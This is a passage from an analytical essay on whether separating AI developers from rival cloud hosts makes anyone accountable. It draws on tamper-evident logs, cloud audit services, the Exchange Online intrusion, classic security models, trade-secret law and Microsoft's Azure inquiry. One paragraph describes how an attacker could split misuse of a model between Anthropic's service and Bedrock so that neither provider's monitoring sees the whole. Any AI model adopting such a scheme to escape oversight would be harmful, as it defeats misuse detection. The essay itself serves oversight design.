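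The person who knows whether a maintenance log entry is true may be the one under suspicion. If a technician copies a disk but records that he replaced it, the hashes can show only that the entry hasn't changed since he wrote it. To test whether the entry is true, the developer needs other evidence, such as the serial number of the disk now in the server.

Hardware can rule out some false entries. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. For each application, a trusted execution environment signs a record that links hashes of the original document, the text given to the model, the model and scoring rules, and the answer. The agency could not later change the score, or claim to have used a different model, without an auditor noticing. A developer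 could log its model's answers in the same way. Bicakci stresses that the record would not show that the answer was right.

### What hosts show their tenants

The large clouds already give tenants some records of what happens to their data. Three well-known services differ in whose acts they cover.

| Service | What the tenant gets | Main exceptions and gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS CloudTrail | A log of commands given through the tenant's account, with an optional check for later changes | Not designed to record AWS employees' access; reads of individual stored files cost extra |
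| Google Access Transparency | A log entry when Google's staff access the tenant's content, with the reason | Access that the law forbids Google to disclose; routine automated processing; work that doesn't target one customer's content |
| Microsoft Customer Lockbox | A request to approve or refuse before a Microsoft engineer sees the tenant's data | Emergencies such as a major outage; accidental exposure during repairs; legal demands for data |

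CloudTrail's optional log file integrity validation uses a hash chain. Every hour, AWS delivers a signed file that lists the hashes of that hour's log files and links back to the previous hour's signed file. A tenant can use the chain to detect whether someone has altered or deleted a log file since AWS delivered it. This helps against an intruder who takes over an administrator's account and tries to hide the evidence, but much less against AWS, which writes the log, calculates the hashes and holds the signing key. A tenant that promptly copies the signed files to another company's storage can at least prevent AWS from altering the logs later without detection.

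Google and Microsoft report their own employees' access, which is closer to what a developer with a rival host needs. Microsoft's service is stricter because the tenant can refuse access. Most of the exceptions are reasonable, since a tenant would not want an engineer to wait for its approval while an outage spread, and a host can't break a court's secrecy order. But the host decides whether an exception applies, and the tenant may never learn that the host used one. The services also record access through the host's software, so they would probably miss a technician who used a physical probe.

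### The log that revealed the Exchange Online intrusion

A tenant can't use a log it can't see, even if the host keeps it honestly. In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and security executives. The board found that the group had reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals.

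The intruders had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. They used it to forge tokens, the digital passes that Microsoft's login system issues to users after verifying their identity. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too. Microsoft's systems accepted the forged tokens and raised no alarm.

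The US State Department discovered the intrusion. It had bought a premium licence, G5, which included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its analysts had studied which applications normally read the department's mail and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to warn them of anything unusual. The rule had caused false alarms before, but when it produced several warnings on 16 June, the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

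The US cybersecurity agency CISA later imitated the theft and concluded that the intruders must have left entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. But the State Department was one of the few victims, perhaps the only one, that had paid for that log. A week after the State Department's call, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim, and switched on the premium logging. The log recorded only new events, because Microsoft hadn't collected the earlier data for customers without the licence.

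The Commerce Department asked for the logs that Microsoft's own teams had used but received only some of them. Microsoft first said the intruders had entered the department's mailboxes on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. British victims also lacked premium logs, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had difficulty checking Microsoft's account of earlier events.

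Microsoft itself lacked important records. It investigated 46 theories of how the intruders had obtained the key but had no logs that could settle the question. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, that the key had been in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

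The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that hosts stop charging extra for security logs. Under its proposed minimum standard, customers could see all access to their business data, including the host's own, and hosts would keep these logs for at least six months. The board also recommended that hosts keep access logs for their most powerful keys while each key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

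Free logs would not have been enough for every victim. The board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to. An AI developer would have the staff to do it, but if it suspected its host, it would have the harder problem of looking for evidence in a log that the host had written. The State Department did not have this problem when it used Microsoft's log, because Microsoft also wanted to catch the intruder.

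### When the developer cannot see the prompts

A developer that sells its model through a host's platform can end up with fewer records than the host. Amazon Bedrock, for example, is an AWS service that offers models from Anthropic and other developers. AWS says that in the standard arrangement, the developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies it into an account run by Bedrock's staff. The developer can't access that account, so it can't see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

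AWS also says that Bedrock does not store prompts and answers by default. A customer can turn on logging, which saves them to the customer's own storage. Many conversations therefore have no readable record unless the customer keeps one.

This arrangement is useful to customers such as banks, which can ask Claude about confidential loans without giving Anthropic the documents. It almost fully protects customers from having the developer read their data, although they still have to trust AWS.

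The same protection makes misuse harder for the developer to detect. When customers use Anthropic's own service, the company can run automated checks on prompts, compare suspicious accounts and ban their users. On Bedrock, it has to rely on the model's training to refuse harmful requests, AWS's automated abuse detection, and any information AWS chooses or has agreed to share. An attacker could plan a break-in through Anthropic's service and write the malicious code through Bedrock, so that each company could see only half of the activity, which might look harmless on its own.

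The blind spot could be large, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through Amazon's and Google's platforms, though Google's terms may differ from Amazon's. A developer could reduce it by asking the host to run the developer's detection software inside the closed account and report only the most serious cases. The developer would then learn more about misuse without reading ordinary customers' prompts, but the host would control both the software and the reports.

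### Comparing two logs of the same night

If a developer and its host both record events on the same machines, an examiner can check one log against the other. Suppose the developer rents a server from a rival host but runs its key service at another site, so the server has to request a key whenever it loads the weights. Each company keeps its log in a Merkle tree and sends the other its latest root every hour.

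At nine one morning, the developer complains that someone interfered with the server overnight. The host replies that a technician replaced a faulty power supply. An examiner obtains the developer's and the host's logs.

| Time | Host's log | Developer's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 02:05 | Technician's badge opens the hall door | |
| 02:12 | Technician reports switching off server 17 | Server 17 stops sending status messages |
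| 02:19 | | Key service releases the key to server 17 |
| 02:31 | Technician reports that the repair is finished and server 17 is on | |
| 02:33 | | Key service releases the key to server 17 |

The examiner first recalculates both roots and compares them with those the companies exchanged at 03:00, six hours before the complaint. They match, so neither company has changed its entries since that exchange. Both logs record the shutdown at 02:12, which suggests that the clocks agree and that the key release at 02:19 is not a mistimed copy of the one at 02:33.

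The host's log shows that the server was off at 02:19, but the developer's log shows the server requesting a key at that time. Either the technician's report is incomplete or the developer invented the request. The request includes an attestation that only the server's hardware should be able to sign, but the developer could have copied an old one. The examiner searches the developer's earlier entries for the same attestation and doesn't find it.

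The examiner then asks for the host's network switch records, which the 03:00 root also covers. The switch writes these automatically, and they show a brief exchange between server 17 and the developer's key service at 02:19. The server was therefore on, and the technician's report was wrong.

The weights may have been in the server's memory for up to 12 minutes while a technician stood next to it and the host's log listed it as off. He may have switched the server on to test the new power supply, found a loose cable, and recorded only the final restart. He may also have attached equipment to read the memory. Neither log can show whether he did, though camera footage might. But the host can no longer add an entry for a test at 02:19 to support the innocent explanation, because the developer has had the root of the host's log since 03:00.

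If the switch had recorded no exchange, the examiner would have had more reason to suspect the developer, though the host could also have removed the record before sending its root. If the host had also run the key service, it would have written nearly all the entries in both columns, and it could have left out the release at 02:19 before anyone else saw a root.

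## How commercial secrecy differs from the institutional purposes of partitioning

Armies, banks and laboratories divided up shared computers long before AI developers rented space from their competitors, and their different reasons for doing so led to different rules. *Computer Security Policy Issues* (Ware, 1987) compared the threats that governments and companies faced and discussed whether both could share the same security objectives. The purpose of a partition matters on a shared AI site because one that hides Claude's weights from SpaceX may not help someone who needs to know what Claude did.

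### Secrets and clearances

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled a computer that people with different security clearances could share. They worked at MITRE, a research organisation, on a project for the US Air Force. In their model each file has a classification, such as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and may also belong to need-to-know categories, such as particular projects. Each person has a clearance and a set of categories. A person may read a file only if

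clearance ≥ classification, and the person's categories include all of the file's categories.

An officer with Top Secret clearance and the category "submarines" therefore can't read a merely Secret file that belongs to both "submarines" and "codes".

This rule alone would let a malicious program copy a Top Secret file into a Confidential one, where people with less clearance could read it. Bell and LaPadula later added a rule about writing, the \*-property ("star-property"). As Rushby (1986) restates it in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, each user works at a chosen level, no higher than their clearance, and may neither read anything above that level nor alter anything below it. An officer who has been reading Top Secret files must switch to the Confidential level to write a Confidential memo, and loses access to the higher files while writing. The rule exempts only users whom the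 system's owner trusts to put information in the right place.

These rules protect secrecy and little else. A clerk working at the Confidential level may add lines to a Top Secret file that he can't read, so he could fill it with nonsense. The rules also don't require anyone to keep a history of who read what. (Noninterference is a stricter test of secrecy, because it also counts covert channels.)

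The Bell-LaPadula model also needs an authority that everyone on the machine accepts. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure, by their definition, when somebody raises a person's clearance or lowers a file's classification. Whoever controls clearances and classifications can therefore make any disclosure permissible. This is reasonable in a defence ministry, where the government owns the secrets and grants the clearances. In a rented data centre, the host usually grants access to the machines through its control plane, but the secrets on them belong to the tenants.

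### Correct records and separation of duties

MIT computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that most businesses worry more about false records than about leaked ones. A company can survive a competitor seeing its stock list, but it's in much more trouble if the list is wrong or if a clerk can pay himself for goods that never arrived. Their paper prompted a workshop that October, whose proceedings are in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

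Clark and Wilson's main rules are these:

- Staff may change important data only through approved programs, never directly.
- The system grants each permission for a combination of one user, one program and particular data, so an employee who may run the payroll program on one department's files can't use it on another's.
- Each program adds an entry to a log that nobody can overwrite, with enough detail to reconstruct what it did.
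- Separate checks compare the data with the outside world, for example by counting the stock.
- No one person may perform every step of a transaction, and whoever approves a program may not run it.

The last rule is separation of duties. In a purchasing department, one employee orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays the invoice after comparing it with the order and the delivery note. A dishonest buyer who invents an order can't also confirm the delivery. The rule fails if the employees conspire, but a fraud that needs three people is harder to arrange and hide.

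The night-time repair of server 17 broke this rule because the technician who did it also wrote the only report. If a colleague had watched the repair and signed the report separately, the start at 02:19 would have been missing only if both of them had made a mistake or lied.

Requiring two technicians to sign would protect the host from a dishonest technician, but it would do little for the developer, since both technicians work for the host. If the host repairs the servers, writes the maintenance log and stores it, those duties are separate from the developer's point of view only if someone outside the host keeps part of the record. For server 17, the developer's own key service kept part of the record.

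### Competing clients

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule from finance. A market analyst who has seen one oil company's private plans must not advise its competitor, but may advise a bank. Clearances can't express this rule, because the analyst is equally trustworthy with either oil company's files, and the restriction depends on which ones he has already read.

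Brewer and Nash group files by company, and group competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst may start anywhere. After that, a request to read file *r* succeeds only if, for every file *c* that the analyst has read before,

class(*c*) ≠ class(*r*) or company(*c*) = company(*r*).

An analyst may read the files of at most one company in each class, so the computer has to keep a record of every file each person has ever read. Brewer and Nash give the example of an analyst who falls ill. Before a manager can give the work to a colleague, someone has to check whether that colleague has already seen a competitor's files, which a list of current permissions wouldn't show.

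Chinese Wall rules also prevent indirect leaks. Suppose one analyst serves Oil Company A and a bank, and another serves Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copied A's plans into the bank's file, the second could read them there. A person may therefore write to a company's file only if they can read it and can't read any other company's private data. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected to how little writing this rule allows and proposed a version that instead adds walls as information moves.

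Brewer and Nash make an exception for "sanitized" information, which anyone may read because it has been disguised to hide which company it came from. They assume that effective disguise is possible, but point out that it requires enough data to prevent readers from working out the source.

The Chinese Wall rule protects clients by preventing conflicts of interest for individual consultants, which *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) describes as its purpose. The rule allows the consulting firm as a whole to hold both competitors' files, and somebody at the firm has to keep the two groups of staff apart.

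### An engineer who serves two rivals

Brewer and Nash's rule for analysts also fits a host's engineers fairly well. Suppose a host rents machines to two competing developers, Developer A and Developer B, and to a bank. An engineer diagnosing a fault may have to read a tenant's crash logs, which can contain fragments of data from memory.

| What the engineer has already read | What the next job involves reading | Under the rule |
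| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Developer A's logs | Allowed |
| Developer A's logs | More of Developer A's logs | Allowed |
| Developer A's logs | The bank's logs | Allowed, but afterwards the engineer may write to neither tenant's files |
| Developer A's logs | Developer B's logs | Forbidden |

The host needs at least as many engineers as there are companies in its largest conflict class. With three competing developers and four shifts, it would need twelve engineers to have someone available for each developer at all times. Even twelve may not be enough, because if all of them have also helped the same bank, none can help a second bank.

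The write rule also causes a problem. An engineer who finds a bug by reading Developer A's logs would normally describe it in the host's repair manual. If every engineer may read the manual, it has to be sanitised, and Brewer and Nash's rule bars anyone who can read A's private data from writing to sanitised files. The host therefore needs a trusted editor who is exempt from the rule, much like the exempt users in Bell and LaPadula's model.

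Encryption lowers the cost of keeping staff separate. A technician who replaces a power supply but can't read any tenant's data learns nothing that could cause a conflict, so the same technician can serve both developers. Only the few engineers whose work exposes them to readable data, and staff who see metering figures, then have to be assigned to a single developer.

In this example the host has good reason to enforce the rule. It employs the engineers, keeps records of what they have read, and earns money from both developers, either of which might leave after a leak.

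### When the host is one of the rivals

If the host also builds models, its own model team belongs in the same conflict class as A and B. The rule then forbids several more assignments:

- An engineer who has worked on the host's own training runs may not read a developer's logs to repair its servers.
- An engineer who has read a developer's logs may not move to the host's model team. Brewer and Nash's history has no expiry date, so the ban is permanent.
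- A manager who supervises both the hosting business and the model team may not see private data from both.

The manager's job is the hardest to reconcile with the rule, because someone has to decide who gets scarce chips. Suppose a planner is given only a sanitised figure, the site's total demand of 300,000 accelerators. If the planner also knows that the host's model team wants 180,000 and that the site has one tenant, the planner can work out that the tenant wants 120,000. With several tenants, the planner could work out only their combined demand. A rival host with one large tenant therefore can't usefully sanitise its capacity figures.

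The same applies to SpaceX's chief executive, who is responsible both for Grok and for the data centres that Anthropic rents. Nobody below him could stop him from reading Anthropic's private figures, though he could choose not to.

Finance has the same difficulty, since a bank may advise a client while trading against it. But an outside body regulates the bank. Brewer and Nash report that the UK Stock Exchange's requirements had the force of law in 1989, and that a firm could defend itself against certain criminal charges by showing that it had followed the policy. Firms therefore had their own reason to keep good records of who had read what.

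No one holds that position over SpaceX and Anthropic under the terms that news reports have described. SpaceX would keep the history of what its engineers had read, employ the people on both sides of the wall, and gain if information crossed it. A court could enforce a contractual version of the rule, but SpaceX would hold much of the evidence.

### Shared research computing

Universities also share computers because few of them can afford large AI machines alone. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme led by the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers access to computing and data that few organisations other than large technology companies have. More than 670 projects have taken part since its pilot began, according to Red Hat, which supplies some of the software.

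Red Hat describes a part of NAIRR where each project can have its own namespace (a named section of a cluster that holds the project's programs and settings) and its own virtual network, which carries messages only between the machines assigned to it. Researchers can form groups with different rights to their data, including groups that cross project boundaries. Researchers who need a whole machine, for example to develop an operating system or test accelerators precisely, can get an isolated one.

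These barriers resemble those in a commercial cloud, but researchers use them partly to control what they share. A project can open its data to collaborators at another university while keeping a third group out. The programme would fail in its purpose if no project ever shared its work, because other scientists need to check and build on the results. The operator still manages the whole cluster, as a cloud host does. Red Hat's account includes no test of whether the barriers work.

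### What counts as a trade secret

The law that most directly supports a developer's secrecy has a narrower purpose. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) include changes that Congress made in 2016 through the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which also let owners sue in federal court. Business, scientific or technical information of almost any kind is a trade secret if it passes two tests:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
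- It is valuable because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

Before 2016 the value test referred to "the public". It now refers to people who could make money from the information, mostly competitors.

Well-guarded model weights would probably pass both tests. Weights left unencrypted on a rival's disks might fail the first, so developers have a legal reason to build strong partitions. Plans for a training run and figures for chip use could also qualify.

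Misappropriating a trade secret means taking it by theft, bribery, espionage or a breach of confidence, and does not include working it out independently or by reverse engineering. A host's technician who copied weights from a server's memory would clearly be misappropriating them. The host's use of metering data is less clear, because the host obtains the figures honestly through billing. If it used them to plan its own models, the developer would normally have to show that the host had a duty to keep them secret or limit their use. A contract clause stating that duty would make this much easier to show.

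The definition of an owner includes anyone who holds a rightful licence to the secret. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models, so it might count as an owner of some of the secrets that OpenAI wants to keep from other hosts.

Trade secret protection has no fixed term, but it lasts only while the information stays secret. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires the information to be "actually secret". If a thief published a model's weights and they became generally known, the developer could still pursue the thief, but the weights would no longer be a trade secret.

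The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, available on the government's document site govinfo, exempts lawful activity by government bodies from trade secret prohibitions. It also protects individuals who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and those who disclose one in a court document filed under seal. These exceptions allow an employee to report wrongdoing, but they don't oblige the company to record anything that would help an investigator.

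### The purposes compared

| | Military secrecy (Bell and LaPadula) | Correct records (Clark and Wilson) | Conflicts of interest (Brewer and Nash) | Shared research (NAIRR) | Trade secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is protected | Classified information | The accuracy of business data | Clients' private files | Projects' data and work | Information that is valuable because rivals lack it |
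| From whom | People without the clearance or need to know | Anyone who could falsify data, including authorised staff | Staff who have read a competitor's files | Other projects, unless invited | People who would acquire or use it improperly |
| Who may see both sides | Anyone cleared for both | Staff and auditors who compare the records | No individual analyst, except in sanitised form | The operator, and collaborators whom the projects admit | Anyone the owner permits; officials and lawyers in some cases |
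| For how long | Until someone lowers the classification | As long as the business relies on the data | Permanently, for each person who has read a file | As long as the project chooses | As long as it stays secret and valuable |
| What counts as failure | Someone has access above their clearance | The data is wrong, or one person can complete a transaction alone | One person reads two competitors' files | A project loses control of its data, or can't share it | A rival gets the information improperly |
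| What records must exist | Labels, clearances and current permissions | A log from which someone can reconstruct every change | A history of who has read what | Lists of members and their rights | None, though proof of the security measures helps in court |

The entry on trade-secret records is the most important one for an AI developer. A company can fully meet the legal standard for protecting its secrets and still be unable to tell what happened on its machines on a given day.

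### Why secrecy alone falls short

This can be put as an argument:

1. A company that partitions a shared site for secrecy does so to keep competitors from learning what it knows.
2. A partition can achieve that even if nobody records what happens behind it or shows such a record to an outsider.
3. Keeping data correct, separating duties and preventing conflicts of interest all need records that someone other than the person they describe can check.
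4. Companies rarely keep or show records that they don't need, especially when the records could count against them.
5. A partition built for secrecy therefore won't serve those other purposes unless somebody adds duties to record and to disclose.

Bell and LaPadula noticed an extreme case of the second premise. Their proof would still hold for a system whose rules prevented users from ever reading anything, which would be perfectly secure but useless. In practice, a company that fears theft does keep some records, such as a log of every request for the key to its weights. But these mostly show who tried to get in, while an examiner investigating harm to a third party usually wants to know what the model did and who told it to.

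The third premise leaves out military secrecy because Bell and LaPadula's rules work without a record of past access. The argument shows that commercial secrecy differs from three particular purposes, and armies that cared only about leaks could accept the same difference.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Companies keep detailed logs to find bugs, bill customers and improve their products, so a developer may have the records an examiner needs, but it's less likely to want to show them. The best evidence of this reluctance comes from American criminal courts, where software companies have had to choose between keeping their secrets and disclosing them for a defendant's case.

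### Secrets withheld in criminal trials

Police and prosecutors use privately made software for tasks such as interpreting DNA samples. In one case a court convicted a man largely on the results of a DNA program whose source code nobody outside the company that made it had examined. Courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have cited trade secrecy in refusing defendants' requests for the source code of forensic software, according to the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*.

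A privilege is a right to withhold evidence that a court could otherwise demand. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) against a privilege for trade secrets in criminal proceedings. She considers it historically unfounded, harmful to defendants and unnecessary for protecting the owner, and argues that it gives companies more protection than trade secret law does. In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) reproduces, she adds that parties can demand very different amounts of information before trial in civil and criminal cases, so applying the same evidence rule to both gives unequal results.

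The companies reply that disclosure could cost them revenue or let competitors steal their work. Written Description (2017), a blog about intellectual property research, summarises Wexler's own explanation that the Supreme Court's *Alice* decision made such software harder to patent, which leaves companies more dependent on secrecy. A company could reasonably say that if it loses secrecy as well, it will have little reason to build the next program. It could add that testing a program on samples with known answers reveals more about its accuracy than reading thousands of lines of code.

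*Innovating Criminal Justice* (Ram, 2018) disputes the claim about incentives and concludes that secrecy isn't necessary to produce well-designed tools. *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* (Samuelson, 2017) agrees with Wexler that judges have wrongly treated the privilege as sound and long established. It also notes that judges created the privilege in most states, so they can correct it.

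The reply about testing has some merit, but a defendant may need the code to find out why the program failed on an unusual sample. A court can address the fear of theft by letting the defence's expert examine the code under an order not to reveal it. Companies regularly accept such orders in patent lawsuits, where the other side may be a direct competitor. Michaels's *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty* compares these lawsuits with criminal cases. A criminal defendant who wants to avoid prison is usually a smaller commercial threat than a competitor.

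An AI developer could face the same demand. Suppose prosecutors accuse a customer of using a model to break into a company, and the customer says the model did it without instructions. The developer's log of the conversation could show whether that is true. A developer that keeps the log in a Merkle tree can disclose that conversation alone, so it would have a weaker excuse for refusing than a company that has to hand over its whole source code.

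On a partitioned site, though, the defendant may need records from two companies. The developer can claim secrecy for its prompts and answers, and the host can claim it for its maintenance and network logs. If either claim succeeds, nobody can compare the two sets of records.

### Two defences of secrecy

One defence of commercial secrecy is that it makes companies willing to admit auditors. A developer may open its logs to an auditor it trusts to keep them confidential, but it will show as little as it can if it expects every document to reach a competitor. AWS, for example, opened its Nitro design to NCC Group, and the public got a report that it wouldn't otherwise have had.

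That example supports the defence only partly, because the review left out much of what a tenant would want to check. It shows that a secretive company can tolerate an auditor, but not that it will choose an audit that covers what outsiders most want to know. The argument above is that somebody has to add the duty to be audited, even if secrecy and auditing are compatible, and that good confidentiality would make that duty easier to accept.

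The other defence of commercial secrecy is that stolen weights endanger the public, since a thief could use the model for attacks. A developer that protects its weights from its host purely to defend its profits therefore also protects the public, as military secrecy would. The public doesn't need to see the weights either, so a duty to disclose them would usually do harm.

The danger that the weights will be stolen is a good reason to limit what the duties cover, but not to exclude records about the weights, such as who requested the key, which machines received it, and which technicians were in the hall. An examiner can read those records without being able to run the model. The danger of theft makes them more important, because a company that discovered a theft might prefer to keep quiet about it. Trade secret law would let the company sue the thief or do nothing, though other laws may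 require it to report the theft. If the thief were a host that supplied much of the developer's computing, the developer would have an especially strong reason to settle privately.

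## Whether separation makes anyone accountable

Separation can keep two companies' property apart for years without anyone outside learning what either company did. Whether it also makes anyone accountable for harm depends on what accountability involves. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. Bovens wrote this definition for public bodies in the European Union, but it fits companies too. He treats the forum as an examiner, though he says a journalist can also be a forum.

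The actor has to feel obliged to come forward, so a company isn't accountable just because it publishes whatever account it likes. But the obligation can be informal, and Bovens accepts voluntary audits. The examiner doesn't have to punish anyone, because the possibility of consequences is enough, and someone else may have the power to impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually can't enforce recommendations, but parliament can put pressure on the minister.

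In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a mechanism for calling someone to account from accountability as a virtue, which is how people use the word as praise. A developer with conscientious staff and complete logs might deserve the praise even if nobody could ever call it to account, but victims of a harm need the mechanism.

### Transparency, traceability and liability

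People often mistake three other ideas for accountability. The night-time repair of server 17, in which a technician's report left out a restart, shows how they differ.

| Idea | What it requires | At server 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Anyone interested can get the information | The host publishes its maintenance log |
| Traceability | Records connect an outcome to the acts and people behind it | Someone can work out who restarted the server, and when |
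| Liability | The law makes a party pay for a harm or punishes it | The host owes the developer money if its technician copied the weights |
| Accountability | A party must explain itself to an examiner who can judge it and bring consequences | The host must tell an examiner why the report left out the restart, and may lose the contract if it has no good answer |

Bovens regards transparency as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, because nobody in particular has to look at the information. Traceability supplies facts, but a company can trace its own mistakes perfectly and still keep the results secret.

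Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage it causes whether or not it was careless, so it can settle a claim without telling anyone what went wrong. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum recommended keeping liability separate from accountability in her 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, arguing that liability starts from the victim's loss while accountability starts from what somebody did.

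### The argument for separation

A defender of partitions could argue as follows:

1. Separation fixes who controlled each part of the system.
2. Neither party can alter the other's records.
3. Those records cover the acts that matter.
4. An examiner can read them.
5. The examiner can impose consequences.
6. An examiner can therefore make someone answer when the system does harm.

Good separation only establishes which company controls what and protects the records. The records cover the right acts only if the companies choose to log them, and an examiner's powers come from law or contract. Separation can even make a complete record harder to get, because encryption that stops a host from altering a developer's data also stops the host from seeing what the developer does with it.

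The argument also leaves out the duty to explain. A log can show that a technician restarted a server at 02:19, but an examiner who wants to know why has to ask the technician. Separate records help mainly with establishing the facts, which is one of several tasks in accountability listed by the political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*. His list also includes applying standards to conduct and building the capacity to punish.

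### A host that did not read its tenant's files

Israel's Ministry of Defense rents storage and AI services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The ministry is not an AI developer, but Microsoft was in the same position as any host that has promised not to look at a tenant's data.

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported on a review of this relationship, which it began after employees and the public raised concerns about harm to civilians in Gaza. Its staff and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in other companies' clouds.

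A joint investigation by The Guardian and two partner outlets contradicted part of this on 6 August. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a "customized and segregated area" of Azure. The reporters had 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, as well as leaked Microsoft documents. Microsoft replied that it had never known of surveillance of civilians on its services. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*, it told The Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the army planned to store.

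Nine days later, prompted by the journalists' reporting, Microsoft opened a second inquiry and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it with technical consultants. In a proposal to Microsoft's shareholders, IPJC (2026), a faith-based group in Seattle, cited the journalists' role as evidence that the company's own checks had failed.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees that nobody had opened the ministry's files during the investigation. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

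Business records of this kind are good evidence of quantity and poor evidence of purpose. The leaked documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's Dutch servers in July 2025, which the reporters equated with about 200 million hours of audio. Their conversion implies

11,500 terabytes ÷ 200 million hours = 57.5 megabytes an hour,

a plausible rate for recorded sound. If the files had been video at one gigabyte an hour, the same storage would have held 11.5 million hours of it. The host's meter would give the same reading either way. Nor could a meter distinguish calls by a few thousand suspects from calls by a whole population, and that distinction decides whether a customer has broken Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians.

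The records were still useful because the tenant had no control over them. After the story appeared, the Israeli army stated that Microsoft "has not been working with the IDF on the storage or processing of data". That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's records of the ministry's storage use. If the tenant had kept the only record of its storage, it could have made this denial without the risk that the host's records would contradict it.

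But the records didn't show the most important facts, which were what the data contained and how the army had used it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that Microsoft and Covington couldn't establish either, because neither had looked at the data. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". By his account, a promise rather than a technical barrier kept Microsoft out. Other customers benefit from the same promise, and a host that opened files after every newspaper accusation would soon break it. A host could instead write an exception into its contracts that lets an independent examiner read a sample after a serious and specific allegation.

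### Who answered to whom

Microsoft examined whether its tenant, the ministry, had kept to the terms of service. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, describes giving the ministry's representatives a chance to show that they had. Microsoft then judged the ministry, and a consequence followed.

The consequence may not have hurt the ministry much. Microsoft's summary cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. In an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, an Israeli security official claimed that the army had suffered "no damage to the operational capabilities". Microsoft wouldn't tell the news agency how it would keep the military from moving the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and a host that can't read its tenants' files would have trouble noticing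 such a move.

It is less clear who examined Microsoft. The company chose Covington, and both worked under the rule against reading content. Microsoft then published its own summary, which The Decoder notes leaves out the departure of the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich. The Israeli newspaper Globes had reported that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the subsidiary's executives knew the army had run out of space for audio files, and that the purpose was easy to guess. If that is right, Microsoft's own employees knew some of what headquarters didn't, and encryption and privacy promises were not the reason headquarters didn't know it.

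Ireland's Data Protection Commission is more independent than a law firm that Microsoft pays. EU law lets it fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it received a complaint citing Microsoft employees' allegations that the company had helped remove evidence from European data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleges the data went to Israel before Microsoft opened its inquiry.

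Microsoft disputes the allegations. It says customers control their own data and that this customer moved its data in August, according to Particle News' *Irish regulator assessing complaints over Microsoft's role in Israeli surveillance*. AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reports that the commission confirmed only that it was assessing the complaint.

Even by Microsoft's account, the files were gone by the time a strong examiner arrived. With a tamper-evident log of the transfer, the commission could establish that the files had existed and how large they were, but not whose voices were on them.

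### A developer that could not see its model's use

In the Azure case the host couldn't see enough. On the US military's classified networks, the party without a view is the developer, Anthropic.

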